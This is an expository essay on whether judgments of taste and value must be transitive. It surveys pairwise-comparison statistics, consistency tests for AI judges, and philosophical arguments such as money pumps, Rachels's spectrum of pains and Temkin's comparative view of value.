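# Legitimate intransitivity and context dependence in judgments of taste and value

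## Consistency as a test of a judge

Transitivity is the rule that when one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. The same rule holds for height and weight, so anyone who reports that A is taller than B, B is taller than C, and C is taller than A has made a mistake. Judgments of taste and value do not always follow this rule. Suppose a reader compares three poems two at a time and prefers A to B for its imagery, B to C for its rhythm, and C to A for its feeling. Her verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking of the three poems agrees with all of them.

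The reader may be unreliable, with at least one of her verdicts coming from inattention or bias, or the poems may have no single order for her to report. Which explanation is right matters in practice because researchers use contradictions of this kind to test judges whose verdicts nobody can check directly. A judge here is a person, panel or AI model that issues verdicts on evaluative questions (how good, beautiful, funny or right something is).

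### Comparing things two at a time

A pairwise comparison is a judgment about which of two items is better. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, traces the method to Ramon Llull, who in the thirteenth century proposed a voting system in which voters compared candidates in pairs. Its main advantage is that people find it much easier to compare two things than to rank a long list.

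Users of the method often assume completeness as well as transitivity. Completeness means that for any two items, one is better or they are exactly equal. Some versions also forbid ties, so a judge who cannot decide has to toss what one textbook calls a "mental coin". If she has no preference among three poems, she tosses once for each of the three pairs. The tosses have eight equally likely results, two of which are cycles, so she will produce a cycle one time in four.

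Judges with real preferences also waver, and statisticians usually treat a pairwise verdict as partly a matter of chance. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each item one score and derives the chance of each verdict from the difference in scores. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose three poems, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a judge picks A over B with probability 0.73, B over C with probability 0.73, and A over C with probability 0.88. Each poem has a definite place on a single scale, yet if the three verdicts are independent, the judge will still produce a cycle about 13% of the time. The rate is 25% if the scores are equal and below 0.5% if they are 6, 3 and 0.

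A single cycle is thus weak evidence of anything, but repeating the comparisons helps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the higher-scoring item wins more than half the time. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then over many rounds the judge will prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C more often than not. A cycle that persists over many rounds does not fit the model, because it would require A to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible.

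Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, point out that the significance of a reversal also depends on the gap between the two items' scores. The two possible verdicts are almost equally probable when the scores are 0.1 apart, but one is about twenty times as probable as the other when they are 3 apart. A reversal is therefore expected noise on a close pair but suggests error on a distant one. Brocai and Becker tested six AI models on two collections of school texts that people had already rated, showing each pair in both orders. A model's consistency on the most distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well it recovered the human ranking, compared with about 0.25 for the closest pairs. These correlations rest on only twelve combinations of model and collection, and the argument assumes that there is one scale to recover.

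### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced a measure based on cycles. A judge compares every pair in a set of n items, without ties. The statistician then counts the circular triads, groups of three items for which the judge's verdicts form a cycle.

Nobody has to inspect the triads one by one. If a triad is not circular, exactly one of its items beats the other two. An item with w wins does this once for every pair of items that it defeated, which makes C(w,2) = w(w − 1)/2 times. Adding these numbers over all the items gives the consistent triads, and subtracting them from the total leaves the circular ones:

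d = C(n,3) − Σ C(w,2)

The largest possible value of d, written d_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. The coefficient of consistence is 1 − d/d_max. It equals 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as the number of items allows.

Suppose a reader compares five poems in pairs, and the poems win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. Five poems make ten triads, of which 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 are consistent, so the number of circular triads, d, is 3. The maximum for five items is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

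That result is slightly worse than the average from tossing a coin for every pair, which is 2.5 circular triads and a coefficient of 0.5. (The coin's average coefficient depends on the number of items, n: it is 0.375 for six and about 0.14 for twenty, so a coefficient means little unless one knows n.) But a single departure from a consistent ranking can produce the reader's result. Suppose she ranks the poems A, B, C, D, E and follows that ranking in nine of her ten verdicts, but chooses E over A. The poems then have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, and that one choice creates all three circles, each made up of A, E and one of the other poems.

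Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, complained that Kendall and Babington Smith had given only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting triads. Slater's alternative is the smallest number of verdicts whose reversal would produce a ranking, and for the five poems that number is one.

An example from the 1940 paper, reproduced in the University of Tübingen's *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency*, has the same feature. A dog chose between samples of six foods. It took meat over biscuit, chocolate, pear and cheese, and took each of those four over apple, but it took apple over meat. The dog produced five circular triads out of a possible eight, for a coefficient of 0.375, which is the average for choices made by coin toss. Four of the five circular triads include the choice of apple over meat. If that choice and one of the choices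 among biscuit, pear and cheese were reversed, the dog would have a perfect ranking.

### What a low coefficient can mean

Kendall and Babington Smith intended the coefficient as a test of the judge's reliability, and much later work also treats inconsistency as a sign of unreliability. Brunelli (2018), in *A survey of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, describes comparisons as a way to estimate "how irrational" an expert's judgments are. These experts state their judgments as ratios. If an expert says the first item is twice as important as the second, and the second is three times as important as the third, they should say the first is six times as important as the third. An answer of four would be a small inconsistency, and an answer of one-fifth would be a large one.

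Treating inconsistency as unreliability also determines whose opinions enter the data. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024) asked people where a town's name should sit relative to its dot on a map, which is close to a pure question of taste. Each participant made 84 comparisons among eight positions. The researchers used circular triads, along with measures such as response time, to screen out inconsistent participants, removing 27% of the sample. Some of those people were surely rushing, since session recordings showed workers ignoring the instructions. But the screening could also have removed careful participants whose preferences really were circular.

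The same study lists other causes of inconsistency besides incompetence: attention may shift during the task, or the items may be too similar. Its results fit the second explanation. Among the participants who remained, two groups had clear and different favourites, with average coefficients of 0.83 and 0.84. A third group of 91 people averaged 0.44 and hardly agreed on where to place the names. These people may have been careless or had no strong preferences.

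In *Further contributions to the theory of paired comparisons* (1954), Kendall later suggested that cycles can arise because a person stating a preference may be weighing several factors at once. He counted it in favour of paired comparisons that they can show these cycles, which a ranking cannot express.

Suppose the three poems from the beginning rank A, B, C on imagery; B, C, A on rhythm; and C, A, B on feeling. When comparing two poems, the reader prefers the one that ranks higher on two of the three qualities. She therefore prefers A to B for its imagery and feeling, B to C for its imagery and rhythm, and C to A for its rhythm and feeling. Her verdicts form a cycle even though she has perceived every quality correctly and applied one rule throughout. (Condorcet's paradox, in which majority votes form a cycle, has the same structure, with voters in place of criteria.) One can still object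 that her rule is bad because it ignores how far ahead a poem is, but that is a different charge from carelessness and needs its own argument.

Comparing different people's judgments can help tell these causes apart. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) notes that participants who each choose inconsistently can still agree closely with one another if they make the same inconsistent choices. Careless people would be unlikely to do this, because their mistakes should differ. If everyone on a panel prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the cause is more likely to be something in the items, the question, or a bias the panel shares.

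A judge can have a high coefficient without judging well. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), which applies the measure to AI models that set priorities for emergency care and housing, describes a procedure that shuffles the candidates at random and then reports every comparison according to that order. The results contain no circular triads, but also no information about the candidates. Nor can the coefficient detect a perfectly consistent prejudice. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (2018) reasonably states that consistent preferences do not establish that a decision maker is rational, but that strong inconsistency plausibly indicates a problem. For questions of taste, it is hard to say whether that problem lies with the judge.

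### Why AI gave the test new importance

Developers train language models partly on the choices of raters, who compare two answers and pick the better one. A reward model, commonly built on the Bradley–Terry formula, converts the raters' combined choices into scores, and training pushes the language model toward answers that score well. These scores can't represent a stable cycle, in which raters consistently prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because any set of scores ranks the three answers in some order or ties them.

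AI models have also become judges. They grade other models' answers, supply rewards during training and select the best of several drafts. Checking their verdicts against people's is slow, and it gets harder as the work approaches or passes what people can assess. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), twenty graduate-level researchers compared pairs of answers. A comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when they all came from one model. People also disagree with each other, and Feng and colleagues cite agreement of only 63% to 66% in two widely used collections of human verdicts.

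They responded with a test called SAGE, which uses no human verdicts. It contains 650 questions with six answers each. The AI judge compares all fifteen pairs of answers to each question, in both orders, and may declare a tie. One measure is how often swapping the order changes the verdict. The other, which is close to Slater's, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a proper ranking, with ties allowed. By these measures, even the best models tested were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

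Feng and colleagues treat such failures as a fault in the judge. They infer that the model has no steady principle for the question, so its standard shifts from one pair to the next, which they call situational preference. In support, they report that having the model write its own criteria beforehand reduced the order-swap inconsistency by 16.1% and the ranking violations by 11.0%. Their explanation closely resembles Kendall's remark about several factors, but Kendall valued paired comparisons partly because they let such effects appear, whereas SAGE counts them against the judge. The improvement from written criteria does not settle whether the inconsistency was a fault, because fixed criteria will make a judge more consistent even if they are the wrong ones.

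### The assumption of a right answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalized this way of testing AI in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A consistency check looks for contradictions among a judge's answers without requiring the right answers. They adapted the idea from software testing, where engineers run a program on related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. They were motivated by the prospect of models that make better decisions than any human, since no human could grade those decisions.

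A consistency check pairs a relation P among questions with a relation Q among their true answers, where Q must hold whenever P does. The tester looks for cases where the questions satisfy P but the model's answers violate Q. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the tester cannot tell which.

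The researchers tested this in chess, forecasting and law. Mirroring or rotating a chess board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who should win, but in one position it changed a superhuman chess program's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%. GPT-4, then a leading model, gave markedly incompatible probabilities to an event and its negation in 10.9% of question pairs. In 78 of 1,560 criminal cases, the older GPT-3.5-turbo refused a defendant bail but granted it after the researchers made the criminal record worse.

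These tests depend on a premise that Fluri and colleagues state, that the truth is "unknown (but it exists)". This is hard to dispute for chess and forecasting, since a position has a definite result under best play and Argentina will either win or not. The premise is harder to apply to law, where Fluri and colleagues concede that people often contest whether a decision is correct. The bail test assumes only that a worse record should not help a defendant, so it can be used even if there is no correct decision in any defendant's case. That assumption is itself a value judgment, though one that few people would reject.

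For the three poems, P is the claim that the three questions cover every pair among A, B and C, and Q is the claim that the true answers do not form a cycle. If both hold and the reader's verdicts form a cycle, at least one verdict is wrong. The inference is valid, but it assumes that each question has a correct answer and that the correct answers are transitive. If neither A nor B is better and they are not equal, a reader who has to choose can pick either without being mistaken about the poems. If "better than" can itself be cyclic, three correct answers can form a cycle.

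*JudgeProfile* (2026) bears on the first of these assumptions. It asked 19 AI judges which of two answers was better overall and which was better on particular attributes. Pairs of judges who picked the same winner agreed on 91.9% of attribute judgments, and pairs who picked different winners agreed on 85.9%. In one case, all 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 whose judgment of insight did not depend on the order of presentation found answer A more insightful, but the judges split on which answer was better. They seem to have disagreed about how much insight matters relative to specificity. A correct weighting may still exist, and half the judges could be weighing badly. But anyone who claims this has to defend a weighting, which a consistency check cannot supply. To treat a cycle in matters of taste as a fault in the judge, one needs an argument that does not start by assuming a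 right answer.

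## The case for requiring transitive judgments

Some philosophers hold that a cycle of judgments always contains a mistake, whether the subject is height or poetry. Some of their arguments are about meaning. They argue that, given what "better than" means, three verdicts that form a cycle cannot all be true. Other arguments are about choice. They argue that anyone whose preferences form a cycle would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for nothing.

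### "Better" as the comparative of "good"

"Better" is the comparative of "good", just as "taller" is the comparative of "tall". In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome applies this to the properties as well as the words. Any property that comes in degrees has a comparative, and betterness, as the comparative of goodness, shares the features that comparatives have in general. If transitivity is one of those features, a reader who ranks three poems in a circle makes the same mistake as someone who ranks three people's heights in a circle, even though nobody can measure a poem.

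In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) use ordinary speech to support the transitivity requirement. Anyone who says that the soup is better than the salad and the salad better than the dessert, but denies that the soup is better than the dessert, seems to contradict herself. This impression does not depend on knowing anything about food or goodness. Dorr and colleagues borrow an example in which someone invents the word "glof" and says, truthfully, that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred. Listeners can tell that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what the word means.

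Some English phrases look like comparatives but can form a cycle. Going the short way round the globe, Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York is more westerly than Istanbul, and Istanbul is more westerly than Tokyo. Dorr and colleagues reply that it takes effort to use "more westerly" this way, and that the phrase then no longer combines the ordinary meanings of "more" and "westerly". Anyone defending a true cycle among poems by this analogy would have to show that critics already use "better" in some such special way.

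Dorr and colleagues claim only that transitivity holds as long as the words keep one meaning throughout. If the reader meant "more vivid" when she put A over B and "more moving" when she put C over A, her verdicts can all be true, because she was answering different questions. Before counting a cycle against her, a tester must check that she was answering the same question each time.

Using different criteria for different pairs does not by itself justify intransitive judgments. Bosco (2020), in *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity*, imagines people who want to rank a mixed collection of objects by volume but do not know the formulas. They compare square-based prisms of equal height by the length of the base, objects of the same material by weight, and waterproof objects by the water they displace. The criterion changes from pair to pair, but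 volume is a single quantity, so a cycle in the ranking would prove that somebody had measured badly. Whether the quality of a poem is also a single quantity remains an open question.

### An argument that does not assume transitivity

Larry Temkin, the best-known opponent of requiring transitivity, accepts that "better than" has one sense that is transitive as a matter of language, but thinks it also has another, important for ethics, that need not be. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, therefore argues from a principle that does not mention transitivity: if x is good and y is better than x, then y is good too. It follows that if one item in a cycle is good, they all are. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If C is good, so is B, and therefore so is A.

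Nebel partly bases his case for the principle on language. On a common account of adjectives like "tall", a person is tall if they reach some height above a standard set by the context, and a taller person reaches every height that a shorter one does. He also argues from attitudes. If good things are things we have reason to want, someone who rejected the principle might want x, prefer y to x, and yet not want y. Nebel doubts that anyone could be in that state of mind, let alone rationally.

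Applied to poems, the principle makes trouble for the reader who prefers whichever poem is ahead on two of three qualities. Suppose she scores an ordinary poem and two others out of ten:

| | Imagery | Rhythm | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poem | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Poem X | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Poem Y | 1 | 7 | 2 |

By her rule, X beats the ordinary poem on imagery and rhythm, Y beats X on rhythm and feeling, and the ordinary poem beats Y on imagery and feeling. If a good poem is one that is better than an ordinary poem, then X is good and Y is better than X, but Y is not good. That is a reason to doubt that her rule captures what "better" means, even though she applied it correctly. But the principle cannot rule out a cycle whose members are all good, such as one among three prize-winning poems.

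### Huemer's arguments

Michael Huemer, another critic of Temkin, gives four arguments for transitivity, one of which is the money pump discussed below. His first is that nearly everyone finds the transitivity of "better than" obvious, including people who agree about little else in ethics. Opponents appeal to conflicting intuitions, many of them about enormous amounts of pain or numbers of people, where judgments about a series of small changes seem to form a cycle. Huemer argues that these intuitions are unreliable because people judge such cases by how strongly they feel attracted or repelled, and those feelings do not grow in proportion to quantity. A billion years of pain does not feel a thousand times worse than a million. This explanation is plausible for cases with huge numbers, but it does not apply to the three poems, which involve no quantities to misjudge.

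Huemer also argues that transitivity is true by definition. This argument has two premises:

1. "x is better than y" means that x has a higher degree of goodness than y.
2. A thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing alone, not a relation between it and something else.

Given both premises, each poem has a degree of goodness that stays the same whichever poem it is compared with. "Higher than" is transitive among degrees, so "better than" is transitive among poems.

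Temkin rejects the second premise. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, gives the example of a fine meal, whose value might depend partly on which other meals were possible. But he argues that transitivity can hold even without the premise, because options whose value depends on the alternatives could still be ranked without cycles. Huemer's opponents therefore need a positive argument for cycles as well as a reason to doubt his definition.

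His remaining argument concerns collections. Huemer presents it with a long series of pains, but four poems are enough:

1. Suppose that A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A.
2. If each item in one collection is better than its counterpart in another, the first collection is better.
3. A is better than B and C is better than D, so the pair A and C is better than the pair B and D.
4. B is better than C and D is better than A, so the pair B and D is better than the pair A and C.

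The last two lines contradict each other, since two collections cannot each be better than the other. Huemer concludes that the cycle in the first line is impossible. One could instead reject the second line, and for works of art this is plausible. Two poems may be excellent separately and tedious side by side, so an editor who replaces each poem with a better one does not always end up with a better anthology.

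### The money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) introduces the argument from choice with a story set in 1955. A university can offer a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for rank.

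The candidate starts with contract A. The dean hints that he could arrange C for a small payment, and she pays him $20. She then pays another $20 to exchange C for B, which she prefers to C, and a third $20 to exchange B for A, which she prefers to B. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

She cannot escape just by refusing to pay. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so she would pay some price, perhaps a tiny one, for the exchange.

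A more serious reply is that she should see what is coming. Suppose she knows that the dean will make these three offers, each only if she has accepted the one before. She can reason backwards from the last:

- At the third offer she would exchange B for A, because she prefers A even at another $20.
- Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $60 poorer. Refusing it would leave her with C and $20 poorer, which she prefers, so she would refuse.
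- Accepting the first offer would therefore get her C for $20, which she prefers to keeping A.

She pays once, for a contract that she likes better, and stops. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump, and he proposes another that works on people with foresight. The dean now begins by offering to leave her alone with contract A if she pays $20. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B for free, and if she refuses that too, A for C for free. Once she accepts an offer, he makes no more.

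The dean has hidden nothing from her, so she again reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A for $20 and B for nothing. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays, even though she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

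Another version, in which the dean repeats offers that she rejects, also works against people who reason backwards, but it relies on the doubtful assumption that she would still trust her own rationality after making an irrational choice. The upfront version does not need this assumption, because the choice she reaches by reasoning backwards comes first and ends the series.

Some defenders of cyclic preferences suggest that she should avoid any option that might lead to a result she would never pick from the full list of outcomes. Paying $20 for A is such a result, so she would refuse the first offer. Gustafsson responds with a case in which she holds a lottery ticket with an equal chance of each contract. The dean offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer, for $2, to exchange the contract she wins for the one she prefers to it. She would accept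 any of these exchanges, so refusing would leave her with the same chances of each contract and $2 less. She therefore pays the $1, though she could have kept the ticket for nothing. Her policy cannot help because both paying and refusing lead to something she would never pick from the full list. She also receives only one contract, so the interaction between items that weakens Huemer's argument about collections does not arise.

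### Resolving to refuse

The candidate might instead decide at the outset to refuse every offer, and keep to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and in the upfront version she would end up with A without paying. Gustafsson considers six forms and rejects them all. In the simplest, she turns down C at the last offer even though she prefers it. He replies that it is irrational to choose against one's overall preference at the moment of choice. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she escapes only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do. If the plan makes her unable to accept, she has an option that the original problem did not include.

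She may also care about keeping to her plans. Gustafsson answers that the plan has lost its point by the last offer, because she can no longer pay $20 for A. She can only choose between A and C, and she prefers C. He relies on the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen. This seems the weakest of his replies, since many people think that a plan made for good reasons still gives them some reason to follow it later. Gustafsson acknowledges that he is restricting what a person may rationally care about, which a purely formal theory of choice would not do. Without that restriction, a person determined to keep to her plans can have cyclic preferences without losing money.

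Another objection is that money-pump arguments would also show faultless preferences to be irrational. In one example, someone with such preferences gets an endless series of offers. Each adds to her money, but if she accepts them all, she must give everything back and pay a little more. She seems bound to accept each offer and lose. Gustafsson replies that if she foresaw herself accepting every later offer, she would have reason to refuse the first, so rationality cannot require her to accept them all.

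### Judges who make no trades

Gustafsson's money-pump argument does not depend on anyone actually trading. He assumes that being rational is not a matter of luck, so preferences that would force someone to choose irrationally in a possible situation are irrational even if she never faces it. On this assumption, the argument applies to a critic, a competition panel or an AI model that compares poems, even though they buy and sell nothing and even if nobody tries to exploit them.

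A better defence is that verdicts are not preferences, since a critic can judge one novel to be better and still prefer to read the other. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* treats forming accurate judgments about which options are better as an element of practical rationality in its own right. The argument about preferences applies to verdicts only with a further premise, such as Temkin's suggestion that y is better than x just when one has most reason to prefer y to x. Given that premise, a judge whose verdicts form a cycle recommends preferences that, if Gustafsson is right, nobody could rationally have. A judge who rejects the premise can accept everything Gustafsson says about preferences and keep her verdicts.

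Huemer makes the connection differently. Each trade looks reasonable given the judgment behind it, yet the trader ends up where she started with less money, so there must be a mistake somewhere. He thinks it is most likely in one of the three judgments. But in the standard pump, the mistake could instead be that she considers each trade by itself, and she could correct that by looking ahead, without changing any judgment. Gustafsson's upfront version strengthens Huemer's inference because it works even on traders who look ahead.

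In practice, any cost of intransitive verdicts falls on whoever acts on them. Suppose an editor has poem A on the cover and pays $20 to change it whenever the judge prefers another poem. On the judge's advice, she replaces A with C, C with B, and B with A. She has spent $60 and has the same cover she started with, while the judge has lost nothing.

Even if the money pump argument succeeds, it shows only that a set of preferences is irrational, not that any particular statement about the poems is false. A test of accuracy requires the second conclusion, and only arguments about betterness itself can establish it. Those arguments appeal either to the meaning of "better" or to what follows if betterness is cyclic.

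### What a cycle would prove

If "better than" is transitive, a judge who ranks poem A over B, B over C and C over A has given at least one false verdict, but the cycle does not show which. If the true order is A, B, C, only the verdict for C over A is wrong. If it is B, C, A, only A over B is wrong. If it is C, B, A, both A over B and B over C are wrong. If the three poems are equally good, all three verdicts are wrong.

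With more items, the natural measure on this view is Slater's rather than the number of circular triads, because Slater's measure is the smallest number of false verdicts the judge can have given.

Transitivity does not require a judge to rank every pair. If she puts A over B and B over C but declines to compare A with C, she is not being inconsistent, although her first two verdicts commit her to A over C. She contradicts herself only if she denies that A is better. Faulting her for declining requires completeness, which needs a separate argument. Dorr and colleagues argue for a version of it from the language of comparatives, and Gustafsson does so from a further money pump with more disputable premises. Even Gustafsson does not require her to have an opinion about every pair, only to be disposed to reach one if she made the comparison. A test that demands a verdict on every pair can therefore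 lead a judge into a cycle, and so into a false verdict, where she would otherwise have made no claim.

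## The case that "better than" can run in a circle

Opponents of the transitivity requirement hold that three verdicts can form a cycle and all be true. One explanation they give is that what matters about an item depends on what the judge compares it with. The other is that each item has fixed scores on several criteria, but the right way of combining the scores does not always produce a ranking.

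### Rachels's spectrum of pains

In *Hedonic Value*, Rachels (1998) describes 26 painful lives. Each lasts 100 times as long as the one before, with slightly less intense pain.

| Life | Duration | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | Excruciating agony |
| B | 100 years | Slightly less intense than in A |
| C | 10,000 years | Slightly less intense than in B |
| … | … | … |
| Z | 10^50 years | Mild, slightly worse than being unconscious |

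The argument has four steps:

1. B is worse than A, because making a pain 100 times longer outweighs making it slightly milder.
2. For the same reason, C is worse than B, D is worse than C, and so on down to Z.
3. If "worse than" is transitive, Z is worse than A.
4. But Z is not worse than A, since no amount of mild pain is worse than a year of agony.

The fourth step is enough to contradict transitivity. Rachels also believes that Z is better than A. If that is right, the 26 lives form a cycle.

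The argument resembles the old puzzle about baldness, in which losing one hair never makes a man bald, but losing all of them does. Rachels replies that the puzzle depends on changes that seem to make no difference, whereas every step from A to Z makes things clearly worse.

A more troublesome objection adds up the badness. It assumes that a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony, and that a long pain is exactly as bad as all its parts together. A year contains about ten million three-second periods, so ten million times a million years of mild pain, or 10^13 years, would be worse than the year of agony. Z lasts far longer than that, so it would be worse than A. Rachels accepts a version of the claim about parts but rejects the comparison with three seconds, which he finds too hard to judge by intuition. He is much surer that Z is not worse than A. But he admits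 that people may fail to imagine how much badness builds up over 10^50 years, so he puts more trust in another example, a series of nine headaches lasting from five minutes to a day.

### Whether the steps reach the end

Voorhoeve and Binmore argue in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox* that the premises do not guarantee a cycle. In Zeno's paradox, Achilles seems never to catch the tortoise, because whenever he reaches the place where it was, it has moved a little further on. A series of pains could fall short in the same way. Suppose agony has an intensity of 100 and mild pain an intensity of 1, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining difference. The intensities are then 100, 90.1, 81.2 and so on, and never reach 1. Every step could be a change for the worse without the series ever reaching mild pain.

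In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson traces the problem to an ambiguity in the premise. It could mean that for each pain there is some small reduction in intensity that a long enough extension outweighs, in which case the reductions may shrink as the series goes on. Or it could mean that a single small reduction works for every pain. On the second reading, the series must eventually reach mild pain. For example, steps of 3 take the intensity from 100 to 1 in 33 moves. Carlson finds this reading just as plausible as the weaker one. He adds that people can probably distinguish only a finite number of levels of pain, which would rule out an endless series anyway. His repair makes the argument valid but leaves open whether its premises are true.

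### Whether to trust the judgments

The evidence for the premises is mostly that people find them obvious. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, uses a similar series that begins with two years of torture and ends with one extra mosquito bite a month for a very long life. He has put the two key comparisons to audiences totalling thousands of people, and estimates that over 95% prefer a shorter, slightly worse pain to a longer, slightly milder one, and prefer the mosquito bites to the torture.

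These are a lecturer's estimates from his own audiences, and Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, doubts that the judgments are so widespread. He discusses a parallel series about saving different numbers of people from different harms, and the only relevant study he knew of found that a minority of respondents held both views needed for a cycle.

Voorhoeve also explains why the judgments might be wrong, using an account he developed earlier in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample*. When two options are nearly alike in one respect, people concentrate on the respect in which they differ. Neighbouring pains in the series have similar intensities, so people attend to duration and give too little weight to the small drop in intensity. When they compare torture with mosquito bites, they attend mostly to the huge difference in intensity and give duration less weight. The weights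 people use therefore shift along the series, which can produce a cycle even if the correct weights never change.

Temkin replied by asking whether Voorhoeve would choose four years of pain at intensity 596 over two years at 597. Few people would. But if the duration doubles every time the intensity falls by one point, the series ends with a mild pain that lasts longer than the age of the universe. Voorhoeve thinks intuitions about such spans are worthless, and that a series fitting into something like a human life needs much larger steps. Temkin has suggested that seven steps might be enough to get from one year of torture to 128 years of mosquito bites. With steps that large, it is no longer obvious that each one is a change for the worse.

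Voorhoeve claims only that at least one judgment in the series is suspect, without claiming to know which one is mistaken. His explanation could also apply to art, unlike Huemer's, which appeals to people's poor grasp of large quantities. A reader comparing two poems with similar imagery, for example, might give too much weight to a difference in rhythm. Nebel instead attacks the series with variations that mix good experiences with bad ones. These would force the series' defenders to rank something good below something that is not good.

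### Value that depends on the comparison

If the judgments are sound, something must explain how they can all be true. Temkin contrasts two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good something is depends only on its own features, so a judge could in principle score it without looking at anything else. On the Essentially Comparative View, which factors matter, or how much they matter, can depend on what it is compared with.

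Temkin thinks the pain series reflects the Essentially Comparative View. It seems right to compare neighbouring pains by multiplying intensity by duration, but wrong to let many trivial discomforts, such as mosquito bites, add up to something worse than torture. If the right method depends on which pains are being compared, every verdict in the cycle can be correct.

Temkin once concluded that "better than" is not transitive. He now claims only that three attractive principles conflict: transitivity, the trade-off between neighbouring pains, and the refusal to trade torture for any number of mosquito bites. He thinks we must give up one of them, but he cannot decide which.

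Giving up transitivity would make a common way of choosing less reliable. A car buyer with seven models to choose from might test-drive two, discard the worse one, compare the winner with a third, and so on. Temkin points out that this saves effort only because she assumes no discarded car could beat the final winner. If the cars can form a cycle, the result may depend on the order in which she drives them.

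Handfield replies that comparison-dependent value does not by itself produce cycles. If value depends on the alternatives, a statement that A is better than B is incomplete until one adds which options are available. The supposed cycle then becomes three statements:

- A is better than B when the options are A and B.
- B is better than C when the options are B and C.
- C is better than A when the options are C and A.

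No single list of options appears in all three, so they do not show that "better than" is cyclic for any one list. Handfield therefore asks whether transitivity holds when the list stays fixed, and finds nothing in Temkin's examples that suggests it fails. Transitivity in this sense still matters for choice because it guarantees at least one option that is not worse than any other, whereas in a cycle every option is worse than some other option.

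Voorhoeve reaches a similar result by describing the options more fully. Curing billions of people of a very slight impairment may be right when the alternative is to cure ten thousand of a considerable one, but wrong when the alternative is to save a life. He treats curing the billions while someone dies as a different option from curing them when nobody's life is at stake, so the verdicts no longer form a cycle.

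These replies also apply to the reader of the three poems. She saw the poems two at a time, so each of her verdicts concerned a different list. If she had all three in front of her while comparing each pair, the list would stay the same, and only a cycle that still occurred then would contradict transitivity in Handfield's sense.

### Fixed scores that still form a cycle

A relation can also form cycles when nothing about the items changes from one comparison to the next. Handfield invents the word "ertnog" to show this. If two objects differ in height by at least two inches, the taller one is more ertnog. If their heights are closer than that, the heavier one is. Suppose three objects have these measurements:

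| | Height (inches) | Mass (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 4 |
| C | 13 | 3 |

A is more ertnog than B because A is heavier, and B is more ertnog than C because B is heavier. But C is more ertnog than A because C is two inches taller. The heights and masses stay the same throughout, and there are no measurement errors.

In 2014, Temkin, in *Reply to Persson*, doubted that value could work like this. The philosopher Ingmar Persson had proposed that fixed values might still produce cycles, and Temkin answered that nobody had yet given even the "broadest sketch" of such a view. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, supplies one. He separates three principles that discussions of transitivity often run together:

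- **Scores:** A is better than B exactly when A's value is higher than B's in a comparison of the two.
- **Internal Scoring:** an item's value stays the same whatever the judge compares it with.
- **1D Scoring:** one can assign a number to each value so that a higher value always has a larger number.

Together, these principles imply transitivity. To prove this, Muñoz supposes that A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. By Scores and Internal Scoring, each item has one fixed value. A's value is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's, but A's is not higher than C's. By 1D Scoring, numbers a, b and c can represent these values, with a > b and b > c. Then a > c, so A's value is higher than C's, which contradicts the supposition.

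The last part of the proof depends entirely on 1D Scoring, because Scores and Internal Scoring don't determine whether "higher" is transitive among values. If values are lists of numbers, with one entry per criterion, rather than single numbers, then the rule for comparing lists determines whether "higher" is transitive.

Huemer's definitional argument has the same gap. Even if a thing's degree of goodness depends on that thing alone, transitivity follows only if the degrees also lie on a single scale.

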